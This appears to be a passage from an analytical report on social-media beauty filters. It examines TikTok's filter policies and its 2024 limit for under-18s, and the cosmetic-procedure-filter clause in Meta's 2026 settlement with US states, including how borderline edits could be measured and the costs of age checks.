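Hurme goes further and argues that the tools encode a bias before the creator makes any choice. This is plausible for presets, which come with a finished look, but less convincing for sliders. If a creator can widen a nose as easily as narrow it, the slider doesn't explain why so many narrow it. They may do so because those are the filters people use.

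TikTok's payments to effect creators could encourage or discourage new beauty filters. TikTok pays some creators according to how much people use their effects, but make-up and beauty effects need substantially more uses than other kinds before they earn anything. Hurme thinks this encourages creators to copy looks that are already popular. It could also deter creators from making beauty effects, since a game could earn money sooner. Counting the new beauty effects that appeared before and after TikTok introduced the higher threshold would help to settle this. The badge for top creators more clearly rewards volume, since it requires at least ten published effects, three of them used in 100,000 videos each.

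TikTok says it removes effects that break its rules or that people use to break them. Hurme found filters still in the menu after TikTok had banned their makers. The bans may have had nothing to do with the filters, so this doesn't necessarily mean TikTok failed to enforce its rules.

Silk Radiance, a filter TikTok made itself, smooths the skin, slims the face and jaw, narrows the nose and plumps the lips, which is difficult to reconcile with the advice to leave natural features alone. Bold Glamour, another of TikTok's own filters, had been used in 296 million videos by May 2026. Doh and colleagues see a contradiction between TikTok's rules and the filters it develops and promotes, and the filters on its menu support that view.

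Rules for creators also can't cover changes that don't come from an effect. In 2021, TikTok altered the faces of users, including Tori Dawn, without their choosing it. There was no outside creator to hold responsible and no named effect to remove.

### Who uses a filter called "Prettiest"?

A filter's name in TikTok's menu may influence who tries it. Doh and colleagues picked ten filters that people often saved and regularly used in videos, then looked at 150 users of each. They took each user's gender from the pronouns in their profile.

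Of the 150 users of "Prettiest", 148 were women, which the researchers report as 98.66%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.6%, so two decimal places overstate the precision. "Princess makeup" and "Pure eyes" each had 146 women, "Hazel Eyes" had 98, and "Posh" had 79, which is close to an even split.

These differences between filters matter more than the high figure for "Prettiest". If women list pronouns more often than men, or post more selfies, they would be overrepresented among the users of every filter, but that can't explain why one filter has almost no male users and another has nearly as many men as women. The percentages include only women and men, so they seem to leave out nonbinary users and people who list no pronouns.

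Doh and colleagues argue that names such as "Pure Eyes" and "Prettiest" link beauty to youth, innocence and purity, and are aimed at women from the outset. The counts fit this argument, but they can't separate the effect of a filter's name from the effect of its look. A man may avoid "Princess makeup" because of the name or because of the eyeshadow. TikTok could test this by showing users the same filter under one of two names, "Prettiest" or "Portrait 4", chosen at random. If far fewer men used it when it was called "Prettiest", the name would be responsible.

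Hurme's survey suggests that names are also used to make a filter sound like no filter at all. One of the filters called "natural", which had 9.9 million uses, smoothed and brightened the skin and added eyeshadow, contouring and lipstick.

### "Ugly facial features" and the For You feed

People may also choose a beauty filter because they think TikTok will show their video to more viewers. In 2020, The Intercept and The Guardian reported on internal documents that listed reasons for moderators to keep people out of the "For You" feed, where most users find new videos. According to Doh and colleagues, these reasons included "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial features", "too many wrinkles" and shabby surroundings.

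The documents concern recommendations, not filters. They don't show how often moderators followed the instructions or whether a filtered face would have passed. But if wrinkles could reduce someone's audience, a filter that erases them would have a practical benefit as well as making the person look better.

Documents from a later lawsuit contain a similar allegation about TikTok's software. According to Hurme, TikTok had found "a high volume of not attractive subjects" in users' feeds and changed its algorithm to favour people it considered better looking. If so, even people who never use a filter would see more conventionally attractive faces. Researchers could test whether a filter changes a video's reach by posting pairs of videos, identical except for the filter, from many similar new accounts and comparing how many people TikTok shows each version to.

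### What the states allege

By November 2024, TikTok faced lawsuits in 14 US states over young people's mental health, according to PhoneArena's *TikTok to restrict beauty filters for teens in new safety push*. The allegations go well beyond filters and include the claim that TikTok designed the app to be addictive. The most detailed material about filters comes from Kentucky's case. The state's public radio analysed internal documents from that case in October 2024.

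Journalists found, according to Hurme's summary, that TikTok's employees and executives knew of harmful effects on users and identified beauty filters such as Bold Glamour as one cause. Employees proposed educational material about image disorders, a campaign on low self-esteem and excessive filter use, and warning banners or videos on the filters themselves. In March 2023, when Allyn asked about Bold Glamour, TikTok wouldn't discuss whether it could worsen people's self-image.

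These documents are better evidence of what TikTok's staff believed than of what filters do. An employee who suggested a warning may have seen internal research, or may only have read news stories. The proposals also do not show that the company as a whole accepted the risk. However, the states can use the staff's beliefs to argue that TikTok suspected a danger to children and kept quiet about it, even if nobody can yet say how large the danger is.

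### The limit announced in November 2024

About six weeks after those documents became public, TikTok said it would restrict beauty filters for under-18s. It cited as its reason a study it had commissioned from Internet Matters, a British nonprofit, rather than the documents. The study, published on 26 November, asked teenagers and parents how TikTok's tools affected authenticity online, according to Digital Camera World's *TikTok finally admits beauty filters impact sense of self*.

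The teenagers and parents agreed that beautifying filters contributed to "a distorted worldview" in which perfected pictures seem normal. Some worried about viewers as well as users, because viewers couldn't always tell that someone had altered a picture. Both groups were comfortable with puppy ears and funny hats. Tubefilter's *TikTok tackles idealized beauty standards by restricting filters among under-18 users* (2024) quotes the study's "clear distinction" between effects meant to be obvious and funny and those meant to alter someone's appearance.

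This is evidence of what families think about filters, not of how filters affect teenagers. A 15-year-old can believe that filters distort other people's view of the world without feeling worse about her own face. The San Diego survey, which separated goofy filters from appearance-improving ones, gives the study's distinction some independent support, though only among students.

TikTok funded the study, which is a reason for care. The study criticised TikTok's product, so it doesn't look like research written to please a client, but a sponsor can still influence which question researchers ask. Asking people which filters make them uneasy leads naturally to sorting filters into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A study of which faces TikTok recommends to teenagers might have led to a remedy more awkward for the company.

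Alongside the limit, TikTok said it would tell people more about whether a video used an effect and how that effect changes someone's appearance. It also said it would advise creators on the "unintended outcomes" of their filters. Both measures resemble the proposals its employees had made internally, although a banner describing a filter is milder than a warning about self-esteem.

### Which effects count?

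Under-18s would still have bunny ears, but TrendWatching's *Protecting teen self-esteem* lists Bold Glamour among the filters they would lose. The rule is less clear for filters that fall between these two. PhoneArena complained at the time that it was hard to tell how meaningful the changes would be.

Part of the difficulty is that there are two possible tests. The study's test is whether an effect is meant for fun or for altering someone's appearance. Digital Camera World describes a narrower limit, on effects that alter the face in a way some people may not notice. The tests give the same result in easy cases but differ on some of the filters in Hurme's appendix.

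| Effect | What it does | Meant to alter appearance? | Could a viewer miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny ears | Adds ears | No | No |
| Bold Glamour | Reshapes the face and adds make-up | Yes | Yes |
| "purplish vibes" | Adds heavy make-up, slims the face and narrows the nose | Yes | The make-up, probably not; the nose, yes |
| "keyboard kitten" | Draws a cat's face in keyboard symbols, smooths the skin, reshapes the lips and slims the jaw | Partly | The cat, no; the jaw, yes |

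The filter "keyboard kitten", which had about 857,000 uses, adds whiskers but also slims the jaw. A reviewer might class it with novelty effects such as puppy ears and leave it available to teenagers. TikTok could avoid this by judging each change to the face separately and barring any effect that slims, enlarges or narrows a feature unless the distortion is obvious. It would still need to decide separately whether to allow skin smoothing. A ban would remove 56 of the 59 beauty filters Hurme tried, but without one teenagers would still get the poreless look that critics object to.

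It is also unclear whether "appearance effects" include TikTok's built-in retouching setting. If they don't, a 16-year-old who can't find Bold Glamour may still be able to smooth her skin with that setting.

### Age, countries and other apps

The limit depends on TikTok knowing who is under 18. TikTok records a year of birth for each new account, and at the same forum it announced further tools to detect users under 13. Those tools could catch an 11-year-old posing as a teenager, but they aren't designed to catch a 15-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth.

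Even a small number of teenagers registered as adults could weaken the limit considerably. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 15-year-olds have done this and, because they are keener on the app, make half of the group's filtered videos. A perfectly enforced limit would then cover 80% of the teenagers but stop only half of the videos. All 1,000 would still see filtered videos of adults in their feeds, though these would be labelled.

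Hurme's method would be an easy way to test whether TikTok enforces the limit for under-18s. A researcher could open two new accounts on the same model of phone in the same country, one for a 16-year-old and one for a 25-year-old, and compare their filter menus. The test should include opening a filter from another person's video, in case TikTok hides an effect from the teenager's menu but still lets them open it this way. Hurme used only an adult account, so the 59 filters don't show what a teenager would find.

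The researcher would need to repeat the test in several countries because TikTok announced the limit at a forum on safety in Europe in 2024. NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (October 2026) reported without further detail that TikTok restricts under-18s from using beauty filters, but the article links to the European announcement as its source. The American app has also had a new provider, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, since 22 January 2026, according to a report that TikTok submitted to California. The European announcement is therefore weak evidence of what American teenagers can use today.

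Teenagers can also get around the limit without lying about their age. NPR reports that Snapchat doesn't restrict their access to filters, and they can make a filtered video in another app and post it on TikTok. A video made this way may be harder to label, because TikTok has no record of which effect the person used.

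## The Meta settlement: defining a banned filter for teenagers

TikTok's limit for under-18s leaves it unclear which effects count, but Meta has to follow a written definition that it agreed to in court. On 26 August 2026, the company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had accused Meta of encouraging excessive use of Facebook and Instagram among children and teenagers. Most of the agreement covers issues such as daily time limits, age checks and payments of up to $17.1 billion, but one clause deals with filters.

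The settlement came in the second week of a trial involving four of the states. Meta denied the allegations, and the case ended without a final ruling on them. The two sides negotiated the filter clause, and no court has found that filters harm teenagers. A court could still do so, because thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts are continuing (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

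### What the clause covers

Meta must block teenagers from using any "cosmetic procedure filter". The settlement defines this as a filter that "distorts, sculpts, redefines, or idealizes a user's face" if the result "cannot be achieved without cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup techniques" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

EconoTimes' *Settling States Face Deadline to Define Meta’s Teen Cosmetic-Filter Rules* (2026) lists fantasy, character and animal effects, parody, and extreme distortions as exempt. Make-up and skin smoothing are also exempt if they leave the structure of the face unchanged and don't meaningfully alter skin tone.

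The rule protects users whose stated or predicted age is 13 to 17. It starts on 27 February 2027, six months after the agreement took effect, and applies only in the participating states. These do not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas, though Texas reached a separate settlement with Meta. A 15-year-old in Miami could therefore still use a filter that is banned for a 15-year-old in Atlanta, unless Meta applies the rule everywhere.

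Meta's earlier rule was much narrower. It banned filters that explicitly promoted cosmetic surgery, such as those that drew a surgeon's marker lines on the skin, NPR reports. A filter that narrowed the nose without mentioning surgery could fall outside that rule. The new clause applies to the resulting face instead. TikTok bans "unattainable" looks, so a creator could defend a narrower nose by pointing out that surgeons can provide one. That defense would fail under Meta's clause, which bans filters whose effects would require surgery.

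The wording is less clear about changes that no surgeon can make, such as much larger eyes. Taken literally, the clause covers these too, because a result that can't be achieved at all also "cannot be achieved without" surgery. But EconoTimes describes the clause as covering results that would require surgery or extreme make-up, which suggests that the results must be possible. Extreme distortions are also exempt, so a filter that enlarges the eyes might be allowed at a low slider setting, banned at a higher one, and allowed again once the eyes look like a cartoon's.

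Animal effects raise a similar problem. If Meta exempts a whole effect because it adds whiskers, a filter like TikTok's "keyboard kitten" could still slim a teenager's jaw.

### Who has to apply it

Meta closed its platform for outside filter makers in January 2025, which should make the clause easier to carry out. It now mainly has to check its own effects, rather than those of many outside creators, as TikTok still does. Because Meta built these effects, it can look up whether one moves the edges of the nose or only paints shading on them. This is harder with a generative filter, where no single setting controls the width of the nose.

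Closing the platform didn't remove the problem, though. According to NPR, a federal judge wrote in the summer of 2026 that harmful filters had persistently slipped past Meta's safeguards, in a ruling that refused to decide the case in Meta's favour before trial. Such a ruling normally means that the evidence is strong enough to need a trial, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that the states were right.

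The states had until 27 October 2026 to send Meta a letter with examples of effects that do and don't meet the definition. The agreement itself has no examples of borderline edits, such as a modest change to the shape of the eyes. NPR reported two days before the deadline that state officials were still struggling to decide which effects should count. There seems to have been no public report since then of the letter's contents or whether the states sent it on time.

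### Lips that are a quarter fuller

Bold Glamour makes the upper lip about 25% taller, and a similar filter on Instagram would be hard to classify. A woman could increase the height of her upper lip from 8 to 10 millimetres with a lip lift, which is surgery, or with injected filler, which usually isn't called surgery. On a strict reading, the filter is therefore allowed, because fuller lips can be achieved without surgery. The name "cosmetic procedure filter" suggests that the states meant to include injections, so their letter would need to say so.

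Lip liner can also produce the same picture. Whether drawing it two millimetres outside the natural edge of the lip counts as "extreme" make-up is a matter of opinion. Researchers could make this less subjective by asking make-up artists to enlarge the lips of, say, 100 people using ordinary products, and photographing each face before and after. If lip height increased by less than 15% in 95 of the 100, a filter that added 25% would clearly go beyond ordinary make-up.

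The measurement has to be precise. The face-tracking network that Google's engineers described places its points with an average error of about 4% of the distance between the eyes. For eyes 62 millimetres apart, that is 2.5 millimetres, which is more than the whole change in the lip. Some of the error cancels out when the software makes the same mistake on both versions of a face. Averaging over many faces reduces the random part of the remaining error, but a test on one person's selfie would lack that averaging and be close to useless.

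Lip liner also can't make the lips stick out further. Measuring the lips in profile would distinguish a filter that imitates liner from one that imitates lip filler, if the filter still works when the head turns.

### A slightly narrower nose

A filter that narrows a nose from 34 to 32 millimetres looks like an easier case, since only surgery permanently moves the sides of the nose. But the clause seems to set no minimum size for a change, so taken literally, it would ban a filter that narrowed the nose by a tenth of a millimetre, which nobody could see.

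The clause also asks whether someone could get the result in another way, and for a small change they can. Contouring makes the nose look narrower from the front, and so does moving the phone. The nostrils are closer to the camera than the eyes are, by perhaps two centimetres, so the camera enlarges them slightly more. If d is the distance in centimetres from the phone to the eyes, the nose appears this wide relative to the eyes:

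apparent width = 34 × d / (d − 2)

The result is 36.4 millimetres at 30 centimetres and 35.2 millimetres at 60 centimetres, about 3.5% less. Holding the phone at arm's length therefore produces a change more than half as large as the filter's 6%.

To measure the filter's effect alone, Meta or an outside tester would have to run it on stored photographs, so that the camera distance can't change, and compare the width of each nose before and after. If the change in width varied from face to face with a standard deviation of 1.5 millimetres, testing 100 faces would measure the average change with a margin of error of about 0.3 millimetres, which is small enough to detect an average narrowing of about two millimetres. The states would still have to decide how much narrowing is too much, and a sensible minimum might be the narrowing that a change in camera distance can produce.

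### Lighter skin and the same shape

The exemption for make-up and smoothing doesn't cover a filter that meaningfully alters skin tone, even if lightening the skin is all it does. Such a filter is still banned only if it produces a look that needs surgery or extreme make-up, and ordinary foundation can make a face a shade lighter. But there would be little reason for the exemption to mention skin tone if changing it could never break the rule. The rule probably allows a small change in tone but not a large one.

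A tester would need to compare the lightness of plain skin in filtered photographs with that in unfiltered ones that had also gone through the app. For example, they could measure the forehead using the CIELAB colour system.

An average over all users could be misleading, because the same filter can lighten darker skin more than lighter skin. A filter that moves everyone's skin a fifth of the way towards a lightness of 70 would raise skin that starts at 65 by one point, which is hardly visible, and skin that starts at 40 by six. The same filter could be exempt on one teenager's face and banned on another's. Meta would have to test it on a wide range of skin tones and block it for everyone if it lightened any group too much. Otherwise the rule would protect teenagers with darker skin the least.

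### Are subtle filters worse?

Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old Californian who campaigns on body image, told NPR that beauty filters contributed to her eating disorder. She welcomes the settlement but worries about what it leaves out. She can tell herself not to compare her face with an obviously fake picture, but finds the comparison much harder to avoid with people who are "just slightly edited".

Her worry is plausible, but the experiments that altered people's own faces don't settle whether subtle filters do more harm than strong ones. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the changes as a whole "will reduce the risk of harm from its platforms". That is a reasonable hope for the filter clause, but no study of teenagers has tested it yet.

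The clause also covers more kinds of subtle edits than Lerner's objection suggests. It applies based on how someone could achieve a look, regardless of whether viewers would notice the edit. A realistic filter that reshapes the jaw and nose could be banned even if every viewer took the result for a real face. Skin smoothing is the main subtle change that the clause clearly still allows.

### Changing fashions and disagreeing states

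Florencia Solari, who develops AI and augmented reality projects for brands, told NPR that states trying to define a beauty filter would first have to define beauty. She said that "Instagram face" was already falling out of favour and that the fashion was moving towards extreme thinness.

The definition avoids part of this problem by referring to surgery and make-up, so the states don't have to say which faces are beautiful. If hollow cheeks replace full lips as the ideal, a filter that hollows the cheeks can still break the rule. A list of examples is more likely to go out of date during the ten years that Meta's obligations last. The clause doesn't fully address extreme thinness, because it covers only "a user's face" and so excludes a filter that slims the waist.

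David Greene, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked NPR what would happen if one state accepted a filter that lifts the eyebrows and another did not. A joint letter should settle the examples it contains, but states could still disagree over effects that Meta releases later. Meta could switch off a disputed effect only in the states that object, or follow the strictest state everywhere. The second option is simpler, but it would let one attorney general decide what teenagers in 46 other states can use.

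### The price of checking ages

Limiting filters for teenagers requires some way to identify them. According to Greene in Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026), Meta must check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states, including adults. He considers this a serious threat to privacy and anonymity. If Meta still hasn't checked a new user's age after 14 days, it must generally treat that user as a teenager, whatever age they gave.

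Even an accurate age check would wrongly restrict many adults. Suppose Meta checks 100,000 people, of whom 8,000 are teenagers, and the software recognises 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 3% of the adults for teenagers. It would correctly restrict 7,200 teenagers and wrongly restrict 2,760 adults, so more than a quarter of the restricted users would be adults.

Without an age check, teenagers can avoid the limit by entering a false date of birth, so the rule is hard to enforce without some loss of privacy. The filter clause accounts for only a small part of that loss, since the time limits and night-time blocks depend on the same check. But the filter rule starts after six months, while Meta has a year to introduce the new age-check system, so it may be enforcing the rule with weaker information about age until August 2027.

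Filters could also interfere with the check, since they can shift software's age estimates by several years. If Meta estimates age from a face, it will have to make sure the face is unfiltered.

### Other tools and other apps

Kelly Frasier, who co-wrote a study of social media and body image in adolescents, thinks lawmakers are "asking the wrong question". She expects filters to become obsolete within a few years as teenagers use AI to create whole fake worlds around themselves. She wants broader rules on AI for minors. Lerner has already used AI to change her nose in a photograph. Teenagers can also post pictures they have filtered in another app.

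For these reasons, the clause will probably have a limited effect, but it isn't pointless. Filters inside Instagram work live with one tap, and some teenagers won't make the extra effort to use an outside tool. Filters also show little sign of disappearing yet, since people were still making millions of new TikTok videos with Bold Glamour three years after its release.

Meta makes a similar argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" and urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The settlement adds a financial incentive, since Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion until both companies make similar changes. But Calvert lists those changes as daily time limits, night-time blocks and better age checks, so TikTok could meet the condition without changing its beauty filters.

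The states might struggle to force a similar filter rule on TikTok. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement includes restrictions on speech that states can't impose directly, because the US Constitution protects free speech. According to IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*, almost certainly no legislature would attempt such detailed control over content. Meta can accept these limits voluntarily, but TikTok hasn't agreed to them. The states' lawsuits against TikTok give them some leverage to seek the same clause in a settlement. They could also ask for the clause to cover body-slimming effects, which Meta's version leaves out.
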